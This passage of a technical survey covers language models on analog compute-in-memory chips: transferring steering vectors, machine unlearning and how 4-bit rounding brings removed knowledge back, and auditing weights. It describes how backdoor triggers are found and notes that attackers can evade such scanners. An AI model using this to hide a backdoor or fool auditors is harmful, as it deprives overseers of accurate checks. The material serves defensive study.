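Using more prompts does not remove systematic errors, including those from programming. Suppose a converter adds 0.6 to the first activation in the example on every prompt. Both averages shift equally, so the steering vector is still (2, 1). But every probe score also rises by 0.6, so the harmless prompts go from −0.5 to 0.1 and the probe flags everything. The harmful prompts still score higher, so a test that checks only the ranking, as Tsatsos's main comparison does, would miss the fault. An engineer can fix it by resetting the offset with prompts known to be harmless. *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via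 Noise-Aware Normalization* (2020) proposes a similar fix for whole networks, which corrects the distribution of their activations after noise has shifted it.

If drift instead shrinks the first activation by 20%, the difference measured on the chip becomes (1.6, 1). This is now the right vector for that chip, rather than the master copy's (2, 1). Averaging vectors from many chips would cancel errors specific to each chip, but not drift that affects them all.

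### Devices trained in place

Two devices that learn the same task from different random starts may represent it in unrelated directions. Suppose a second device behaves like the one in the example, but its activations are rotated by a quarter turn. Its steering vector is (−1, 2), which is at right angles to the first device's vector, (2, 1). Adding the first device's vector to the second device's activations would therefore not move them in the direction that steers the second device.

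*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports rotations of this kind in nine digital copies of Pythia-70M, a small language model, trained from different starting points. At most layers, an autoencoder from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess. McCann then ran both copies on the same text and fitted the rotation that best aligned their activations. With this rotation applied, the autoencoder accounted for 85–99% of the variation. The rotations looked completely random. Steering vectors moved without this correction disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original copy's predictions.

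The correction is incomplete, since individual features still matched only loosely across copies. Sadeghi and Becker also found that transferred directions lose some of their effect. They fitted linear maps between their three models, which come from different developers, using 12,800 ordinary texts. If M_AB converts activations of model A into those of model B, and M_BA does the reverse, the transferred vectors are

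v_B = M_AB v_A and w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A.

The steering vector is converted from A to B in the same way as activations, while the probe has to give B's activations the score they would receive after conversion to A. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over guessing, and transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of B's own. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors translated from another model also mostly steered less well than the model's own.

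Physical devices trained from scratch would probably differ at least as much, because both their hardware and their starting points differ. Devices that continue training from one common model should stay closer together, as Tsatsos's models did. In either case, an engineer who can read a device's activations can compute new probes and steering vectors for it from a few hundred prompts. Fitting a rotation is more useful for an autoencoder, because retraining one takes much more computation.

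Vectors found on a device can stop working on that same device after it learns more. McCann compared an early and a late stage of training in one Pythia model and found that an autoencoder from one stage failed on the other until a fitted rotation corrected the mismatch.

### A test on physical chips

An engineer could test whether steering vectors transfer between chips by programming one model into ten chips and running the same contrasting prompts on each chip and on the master copy. The engineer would compute each chip's vector twice, using a separate half of the prompts each time. If the two vectors from one chip have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but vectors from different chips average 0.90, random noise accounts for little of the difference between chips. Dividing 0.90 by 0.99 corrects for the noise and gives 0.91, which corresponds to a systematic angle of about 25° between different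 chips' vectors.

Similar directions can have different effects, so the engineer should also run each chip with four vectors in turn: its own, the master copy's, another chip's and a random one. Their strengths should be set so that they disturb unrelated text equally. The engineer should also test each chip without steering, because the hardware alone may change the model more than steering does. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, rounding to 4 bits cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 54.5% to 36.5% before they added any vector. For probes, the engineer should keep the master copy's threshold and count missed detections and false alarms. Repeating all these tests a month later would measure the effect of drift. If the devices were trained in place, the engineer would need to test each transfer with and without a fitted rotation.

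A simulation could not settle the matter. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* that the noise models common in training are idealised and miss much of the variation in real analog hardware. Nobody seems to have published a steering experiment on a physical analog chip. The 16-chip flash-memory cluster that ran Llama-3-8B in *Beyond Autoregression* would be large enough for one, but its digital processors would also have to let engineers record and change the activations.

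## Removing knowledge from a model

Steering can keep a model from using certain knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A developer may need to remove it because a person has asked them to delete their data, a text is under copyright, or the knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The usual approach is machine unlearning, further training meant to undo the effect of particular data.

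### What counts as removal

The weakest standard for removal is that the model no longer answers questions about the material. A model that has only learned to say "I don't know" meets it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, that the model should behave as if it had never trained on the data. Another standard is that the model can't easily relearn the material. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack that does this by fine-tuning the model on a very small part of the removed data to recover the rest.

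A model that has unlearned some data should behave like one that never saw it, but even that model could answer some questions about the data. In MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning, a model trained without a set of BBC news articles still scored 33 out of 100 on questions about them, compared with 64 for a model trained on them. It presumably drew some of its answers from related articles and general knowledge. A score of zero after unlearning is therefore more likely to indicate damage to the model than clean removal of the data.

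### How gradient methods remove knowledge

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimises

L = average of log π_θ(y|x)

over the "forget set", the data to be removed, and so makes those texts less probable. The gradient doesn't shrink once the model has forgotten a text, so the weights keep moving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model's other abilities quickly collapsed and it began to write gibberish.

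Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is direct preference optimisation without the preferred answer. It minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

This method's gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and, with β = 0.1, falls to 0.18 once a text has become ten billion times less probable. For a 50-token text, each token's probability only has to fall by 37% for this to happen. Developers usually add a second term to either method to preserve performance on a "retain set" of other data.

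A third method changes the model's internal representation of a topic. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with 4,157 test questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first version minimises

L = |h_new(x_f) − (h_old(x_f) + c·v)|² + α|h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)|²,

where h is the activations at one layer, x_f is hazardous text, x_r is ordinary text, and c and α set the strengths. The vector v is the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" the topic and "You are an expert at" it. A later version, known as RMU, pushes the activations in a random direction instead, which scrambles them. Only the chosen layer and the two before it are updated by gradients, so a device would need a digital twin or backward circuits for three layers rather than for the whole model.

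Two other methods don't use gradients in the removal step. In task arithmetic, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted data and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and sets autoencoder features related to the unwanted knowledge to fixed values.

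| Method | Gradients through the model | Exact writing of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Whole model | Yes |
| RMU | Three layers | Yes, in three layers |
| Task arithmetic | Only to prepare the weight change | Yes |
| Gradient ascent in a digital adapter | Yes | Only in the adapter |
| Clamping autoencoder features | No | No |
| Filtering outputs | No | No |

### Rounding can bring the knowledge back

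Companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what this does to unlearned models. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain term, to two 7-billion-parameter models, one fine-tuned on BBC news and the other on the Harry Potter novels. With a retain term, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, and two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than simple rounding gave the same result as it did. RMU also failed, as the model's score for reciting Harry Potter rose from 14 to 51.

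The table gives the news results for gradient ascent with a retain term, and then for two attempted fixes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct text.

| Model | Recites removed articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
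| Unlearned, 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4-bit | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with noisy regularisation, 4-bit | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Trained without the articles, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

After rounding, the unlearned model was almost indistinguishable from the rounded original. Rounding even restored most of the other knowledge that unlearning had damaged.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. To protect a model's other abilities, developers run unlearning at learning rates of 0.00001 or less, about a tenth or less of what ordinary training uses. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, so that 4-bit rounding has steps of 0.1. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.52 to 0.515, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.00625 and the two values round to different levels.

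This can't be the whole explanation. As with a steering vector smaller than a converter step, a few values move by a full step, which preserves the average change. Here about one weight in twenty moves by 0.1, so the changes average 0.005 with a standard deviation of about 0.022, more than four times the average.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a "sharp basin", a narrow region of weight settings in which it forgets, so a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in random directions, forgetting deteriorated much faster than retained knowledge did.

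### Attempts to make removal last

SURE, the remedy from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses a ten times higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. In the table, it brings forgetting close to the level of a model that never saw the articles, but the model also loses much of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead round the most sensitive weights (about 0.1%) during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. This preserves more of the knowledge meant to be kept, though still less than a model trained without the articles has.

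In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) concentrate the change in an adapter, which they merge into the weights before rounding. An adapter tolerates higher learning rates, so its changes are large enough to survive rounding. In one Harry Potter test, this raised the rounded model's score on retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after its method was applied, rounding raised the model's score for reciting removed news articles by only 4.7 points, to 5.8.

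Khan and Sohel (2026) report more pessimistic results in *DurableUn*. They removed facts about fictitious authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training an adapter, then rounded the adapter to 4 bits. When they had used gradient ascent to remove the facts, rounding raised accuracy on those facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. None of the seven existing methods they compared combined forgetting, retained knowledge and resistance to rounding. Their own method resisted rounding but seems to have destroyed knowledge indiscriminately, since accuracy on the facts it should have kept was about 5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent.

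Two details complicate their results. They call 8-bit rounding harmless because accuracy on the removed facts was zero afterward. But accuracy was also zero for methods that had failed to remove the facts, so their 8-bit procedure probably broke the adapters. They also found that the facts did not return when they merged the adapter into the model and used a common 4-bit format, so whether knowledge returns evidently depends on how a developer rounds the model.

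### What this suggests for analog weights

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether random weight noise restores knowledge removed from a language model. The expected consequences for analog chips are therefore inferred from the rounding experiments.

Rounding weights to 4 bits disturbs them about as much as the noise in the phase-change simulations of Li, Ferro and colleagues. If rounding errors are spread evenly over a 4-bit step, their standard deviation is 3.6% of the largest weight, while the simulations used noise of 3.0% to 6.7%. The figure for 8-bit rounding, which did little harm, is only 0.2%.

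Analog noise, unlike rounding, is random. A cell that should hold 0.515 receives 0.515 plus an error that isn't biased towards 0.52. If knowledge returned only because rounding erased small changes, analog noise would be less dangerous than rounding. If the sharp basin is the cause, noise could be just as harmful, because random disturbances also move the model out of the basin. The experiment with random directions suggests the second explanation. Removal might then hold on one chip and fail on another, or fail later as the weights drift.

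Some analog chips also round. TetraMem's MLX300 stores 4-bit weights, so the rounding results should apply to it fairly directly.

A developer could cheaply test whether hardware noise brings back removed knowledge by simulating ten chips on a GPU, adding different random noise to the unlearned model for each chip, and asking each noisy copy about the removed material. The developer would also need to add the same noise to the original model as a control, because a model can fail to answer when noise has made it incoherent, even if it still has the knowledge.

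### Unlearning on a resistive-memory chip

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, describe what they believe is the first unlearning experiment on a physical chip of this kind. They programmed a small face-recognition network into a 128 × 128 array of resistive memory cells, then removed one person's identity by gradient ascent in a digital adapter, leaving the analog weights unchanged. Afterwards, the network's representation of that person overlapped with its representation of someone else, so it could no longer reliably tell the two apart. Updating the adapter took about a ninety-third of the write energy of reprogramming the array. Similar experiments with voices and artistic styles were done in simulation.

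This meets only the weakest standard of removal. The identity is still in the analog weights, and switching off the adapter would presumably restore it. Lin and colleagues describe the result as suppressing a behaviour, without a formal privacy guarantee.

Writing the removal into the analog cells would also be difficult, because the changes may be smaller than the programming tolerance. Lin and colleagues program a cell by repeatedly writing and measuring it, and in one demonstration they stopped once it was within 2 microsiemens of its target. If unlearning shifts each target by 0.2 microsiemens and existing errors are spread evenly within the tolerance, about 95% of the cells are already close enough to their new targets, and the procedure would leave them unchanged. The developer would have to reset every cell first or use a tighter tolerance. Getting the error below 1 microsiemens took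 about 50 write cycles per cell, which would be 400 billion cycles for eight billion cells.

Digital chips avoid this difficulty. *FiCABU* (2025), for example, describes a small digital processor that uses gradients to estimate which weights matter most to the unwanted data and then reduces those weights.

### Alternatives to unlearning

Developers can leave the material out of training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it introduced in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%.

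Filtering thus doubled the failure rate, but by Moonshot's account the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of hacking probably follows from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better for facts that a model can't infer, such as a private address. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data makes the safeguards of open-weight models resistant to tampering. Noise in analog hardware also can't restore knowledge that the model never learned. Filtering works whether engineers train a device with gradients or a local rule, but it can't satisfy a deletion request that arrives after training.

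Separate data shards reduce the retraining that such requests require. A developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. Deleting one person's data then means retraining only the models that were trained on it. This suits devices trained in place, because an engineer can wipe one device and train it again without computing what to subtract. But each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which would severely handicap a language model. A widely repeated fact would also appear in every shard, so removing it would mean retraining every model.

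Deleting an adapter can remove knowledge exactly if the knowledge was stored only there. For example, a company could train a separate adapter on each customer's documents and delete it when the customer leaves. Deleting Lin and colleagues' adapter would instead bring the knowledge back.

Output filters work with any hardware because they need only the model's text. But the model still holds the knowledge, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the filters may have to store the sensitive data themselves. Filters are better suited to blocking dangerous answers than to meeting a privacy request.

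The most drastic option is to erase the device. If a digital master copy exists, the developer can remove the knowledge there, check the result, and program the chip again. Erasing only the chip achieves little while the master copy survives. Erasing a device trained in place may destroy the only copy of the knowledge, but it also destroys everything else the device had learned. After erasure, an engineer should measure the cells to check that no trace of the old pattern remains. Drift can't replace erasure, because it shrinks the weights gradually and leaves most of their pattern intact.

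### Judging removal without a retrained copy

To check whether a digital model has lost particular knowledge, researchers can compare it with a model retrained without the relevant data. This comparison is unreliable for a device trained in place, because a second device would differ for other reasons too. Instead, an engineer can invent several hundred similar facts before training and randomly choose half of them for the training data. After removing those facts from the device, the engineer compares its answers about them with its answers about the half left out of training.

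Suppose the device correctly answers 12% of questions about the removed facts and 5% of questions about the unseen facts. With 100 questions of each kind, the 7-point difference has a standard error of 3.9 points and could be due to chance. With 400 of each, the standard error is 2.0 points, and some of the knowledge almost certainly remains.

If the device reports probabilities, the engineer can also test whether removed texts are still recognisable by measuring how often a removed text gets a higher probability than an unseen one. The result should be about 50%. Khan and Sohel measured 71% before unlearning and 0% after each of the four methods that removed the facts. A result of 0% is as revealing as 100%, because the removed texts can then be recognised by their unusually low probabilities.

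Prompts can uncover knowledge that direct questions miss. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises key words in the prompt and recovers about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as sampling varied answers at random. An engineer who can read activations can also use the check in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), which translates a layer's activations into words to see whether the removed answer is still in the model.

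Relearning is the most demanding test of whether knowledge has been removed. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found that some unlearned models quickly recovered erased knowledge, while others needed extensive fine-tuning. The engineer can teach the device a few of the removed facts and see whether the others return, then do the same with facts it never saw, as a comparison. If the removed facts come back after 50 examples and comparable new ones take 500, much of the knowledge was still there. The test needs no backward pass, because the device can learn the facts with its own learning rule.

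Testing the removal by relearning puts the knowledge back, however, and a device trained in place has no saved copy to restore. A manufacturer with many such devices could use a few for the test and discard them. An engineer with only one device should do the retraining in a digital adapter and delete the adapter afterwards.

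## Auditing weights and checking which model ran

A developer who has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, or trained it to refuse harmful requests, needs to know that the modified version is the one in use. Four checks can help, and a model can pass one and fail another.

| Question | Check | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the approved weights? | Compare cryptographic hashes | Every bit of the weights |
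| What changed between two versions? | Subtract one set of weights from the other | Both sets, with errors smaller than the change |
| Do the weights hold a hidden behaviour? | Scan the weights, or run the model and search | Accurate weights, or many forward passes |
| Did this model produce this output? | Run the model again | A trusted copy and nearly repeatable arithmetic |

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of the approved weights with a digital signature, and anyone with a copy of the weights can check that its hash matches.

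A matching hash proves that the copy is identical to the approved weights, but those weights may be unsafe. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files, which ordinary security scanners look for, from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours the model learned in training. If the model already had a backdoor when the developer approved it, the hash will still match.

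A hash mismatch can't distinguish tampering from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes nearly all of a model's weight tables. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. None of the 291 weight tables in Llama-3.1-8B stayed identical, and only 2 of 339 did in Qwen2.5-7B. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also changes the hash but not the function the network computes. When Wang did this to part of a small Qwen model, its outputs changed by less than 0.00001.

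### Comparing two versions

How much training changed a model's weights is a clue to the kind of training used. To measure this, an auditor can divide the size of the change by the size of the original weights, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. By this measure, instruction tuning changed Mistral-7B by 0.6%, Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5% and Llama-3.2-1B by 15.6%, averaged over their layers. Long further training on code changed Qwen2.5-7B by 83%.

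Narrow fine-tuning can move the weights much less. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual decision model moved its weights by 6.34, or 0.44% of their total size of 1427.2. But in most of the parts the paper lists, only 2–7% of the weights kept exactly their old value.

The auditor also has to know how the two versions order their units. After Wang's reordering, the cosine similarity between the same layer in the base and tuned models fell from about 1 to 0.002, as if the models were unrelated. The same would happen on an analog chip if the auditor didn't know how the engineers had arranged or rotated the weights before programming them.

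Finding out what a change means takes more work. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split each weight change into separate directions, ordered by strength:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In this singular value decomposition, the singular value sᵢ is the strength of a direction, vᵢ is the input pattern it responds to, and uᵢ is the pattern it adds to the output. The monitor tracked how closely activations matched the 20 strongest output patterns from two weight tables in each layer, and raised an alarm when a match fell outside the range seen in ordinary traffic. In nine experiments with backdoored models, it caught 93–100% of uses of the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. On three models that had unlearned a topic, it caught 36–95% of queries about that topic.

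*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) has the more ambitious goal of answering any plain-language question about what a weight change did. *Diff Mining* (2026) is an alternative when the weights are inaccessible. It runs both versions of the model on the same text, compares the scores (logits) they give to every possible next token, and ranks the tokens that the new version favours. This could suit a chip whose weights are hard to measure, as long as its logits are available.

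### Looking for a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

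These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the model is learning. Scores from two harmless fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in harmless models. Suppose one token scores 9.0, and its scores in harmless models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. It is only half a standard deviation above normal. Another token scores 6.0, and its scores in harmless models average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It is four standard deviations above normal, which makes it more suspicious than the first token despite its lower raw score.

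Khilar tested a method that ranks tokens to find a backdoor's trigger. In two small models, each with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method requires the base model and about six harmless fine-tuned versions of it. Attackers who know the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly, rather than through ordinary training, can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection.

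Low-rank adapters are easier to screen. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarise each adapter in 20 numbers that describe the strengths of its directions. Using these numbers, a simple classifier separated harmless from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy on three small models. The classifier has to be trained on labelled examples, which according to Khilar were 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each model.

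*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year programme on backdoors in AI models, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets and was much less effective on large ones. Searching for inputs that trigger the backdoor took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved.

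A scanner from Microsoft runs such a search using only forward passes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring.
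3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer departs from the usual one.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates reliably changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six with another that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But it relies on the model leaking its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a subtler backdoor, triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with it.

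Of these methods, the Microsoft scanner looks the most suitable for analog hardware. It needs neither gradients nor weights, and hybrid chips usually compute attention digitally, so engineers could read it. The scanner can also succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Engineers would still have to reset the detection thresholds on the chip because noise makes outputs less predictable.

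### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The fourth check is to rerun the model, but even on digital hardware an identical prompt can produce a different answer because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose the format keeps three digits. Then 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

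*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a language model's forward pass gives exactly the same result if a server processes exactly the same group of requests twice. The unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish their work is therefore not what makes language models unrepeatable, though it is a common explanation.

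A server processes whichever requests arrive together as one batch, so the batch is rarely the same twice. The way its software divides long sums depends on the size of the batch. Hundreds of requests provide enough work for each core to add whole sums, but with only a few, the software splits each sum across several cores to keep them busy and then combines the parts. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

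Tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks its most probable next token. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may change. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

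The fix is to divide the sums in the same way whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. Producing 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some optimisation, still 62% longer than with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

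The fix guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that answers at temperature zero varied between them. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation, but they take twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

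Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers and another computes the weight updates. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, when the two programs' numerical results differed slightly, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers applied a correction. When the results matched bit for bit, no correction was necessary. If an analog chip generates the answers and a digital twin computes the updates, an exact match is impossible, so engineers should plan for the correction.

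### Checking with a tolerance

An auditor who can't expect identical answers can still ask whether the differences are small enough to be rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this by reconstructing how a model chose each token. When the temperature is above zero, common software gives every candidate token i the score

zᵢ = logitᵢ + T × gᵢ,

and picks the highest. T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that the software generates from a seed. If the company running the model (the provider) shares the seed, a verifier with the same weights can compute the same scores. The verifier then measures the margin, which is the highest score minus the score of the token that the provider returned.

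Suppose the verifier's two best tokens score 2.50 and 2.48, and a third scores 0.30. If the provider returned the second token, its margin below the best is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A margin of 2.20, for the third token, probably means something is wrong. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so the verifier averages the margins over many tokens. It uses honest runs on trusted machines to set the highest average it will accept.

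The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that output from the altered set-up has a higher average margin than honest output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Alteration | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Cached keys and values rounded to 8 bits | 0.922 | 1.000 |
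| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.769 |

A second version of the method compares activations. The provider multiplies them by a random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few, and sends the result with the answer. The verifier does the same and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and 16 to detect the 8-bit cache. This version shows that the right model processed the text, but the text could have come from somewhere else.

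Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Two matched what they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A large margin therefore shows that the set-up differs from the reference, but not why. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

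In principle, a provider can give stronger evidence by attaching a cryptographic proof that it did the arithmetic correctly. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes to generate the proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. These proofs only work for exact arithmetic, so they could cover the digital parts of a hybrid chip but not the currents in its analog tiles.

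### How much tolerance an analog chip would need

A verifier has to accept any output that an honest provider's machine might produce, so the more those outputs vary, the harder it is to detect an alteration. This is already a problem on GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run with different software had an average margin of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from the model with 4-bit weights. Both averages exclude tokens that the verifier's own sampling filters would have blocked. Karvonen and colleagues did not count that software as acceptable in their main tests. When the provider and verifier used different types of GPU, detecting the 8-bit cache with the same reliability took 7.25 bytes of compressed activations per token instead of 0.28.

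Analog noise is far larger than these rounding differences. In simulations, noise in phase-change memory disturbs the weights about as much as rounding them to 4 bits, so a verifier that accepts a phase-change chip would probably also have to accept a digital copy of the model with 4-bit weights.

Collecting more output wouldn't solve this. Suppose programming errors give honest chips average margins between 0.04 and 0.08, and tampering adds 0.01. With enough tokens, the verifier can measure a chip's average precisely, but a chip that tampering moved from 0.05 to 0.06 is still within the honest range. Large deviations would remain detectable. A wrong seed gave an average margin of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.85 per token. Over 300 tokens the standard error is 0.049, so the average would be about four standard errors above the top of the honest range.

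Comparing a chip with its own earlier activations allows a much smaller tolerance. An engineer can run a fixed set of prompts just after programming, save the compressed activations, and repeat the test later. The programming errors largely cancel, leaving read noise and drift. The comparison detects changes since the first test, but a chip that held the wrong weights from the beginning would pass.

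A hybrid chip chooses its tokens in digital logic, so it can share a random seed. If a processor draws its random choices from thermal noise, no seed exists, and a verifier could check only whether the tokens are about as probable as they should be under the trusted model. This check needs roughly five to ten times as much output to detect alterations such as rounding, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

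### Reading the weights back from a chip

An auditor can also measure a chip's conductances and convert them back into weights. Suppose the largest weight is 1 and a typical one is 0.2. For illustration, let the programming error have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the read noise 0.01. One cell should hold 0.500. Fine-tuning the model as heavily as Llama-3.1-8B was would change a typical weight by 4.5% of 0.2, or 0.009, so this cell might hold 0.509 in the altered model.

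A hash of the raw readings is useless, because the same cell may read 0.521 once and 0.534 the next time. Hashing can work on analog memory if the cells are precise and the weights coarse. If the approved weights have only 4 bits, the auditor could round each reading to the nearest of 16 levels before hashing. The levels are 0.125 apart, so an error of more than 0.0625 gives the wrong level. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, that happens in 3.7% of cells, or about 300 million out of eight billion. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would happen in about three cells. An error-correcting code, which is a small digital record used to repair a few mistakes, could fix those three, and the hash would match.

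Without such precision, the auditor has to work with the measurements themselves. Averaging 100 readings cuts the read noise from 0.01 to 0.001 but leaves the programming error at 0.03. It doesn't remove drift either. Between the first minute and the end of the first day, the values of cells with drift exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 diverge by 7%, which is another error of 0.035 for a weight of 0.5. If the averaged reading is 0.520, the auditor can't tell whether the cell holds the approved weight with an error of 0.020 or the altered weight with an error of 0.011.

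Many cells together can settle the matter if the auditor has both versions on file. The auditor multiplies each cell's deviation from the approved weight by the change expected in that cell, and adds up the products. If the programming errors are independent, the totals for the two versions differ by

(0.009 / 0.03) × √N

standard deviations, where N is the number of cells. With 10,000 cells, that is 30 standard deviations. Noisy readings are therefore good enough to show which of two known models a chip holds.

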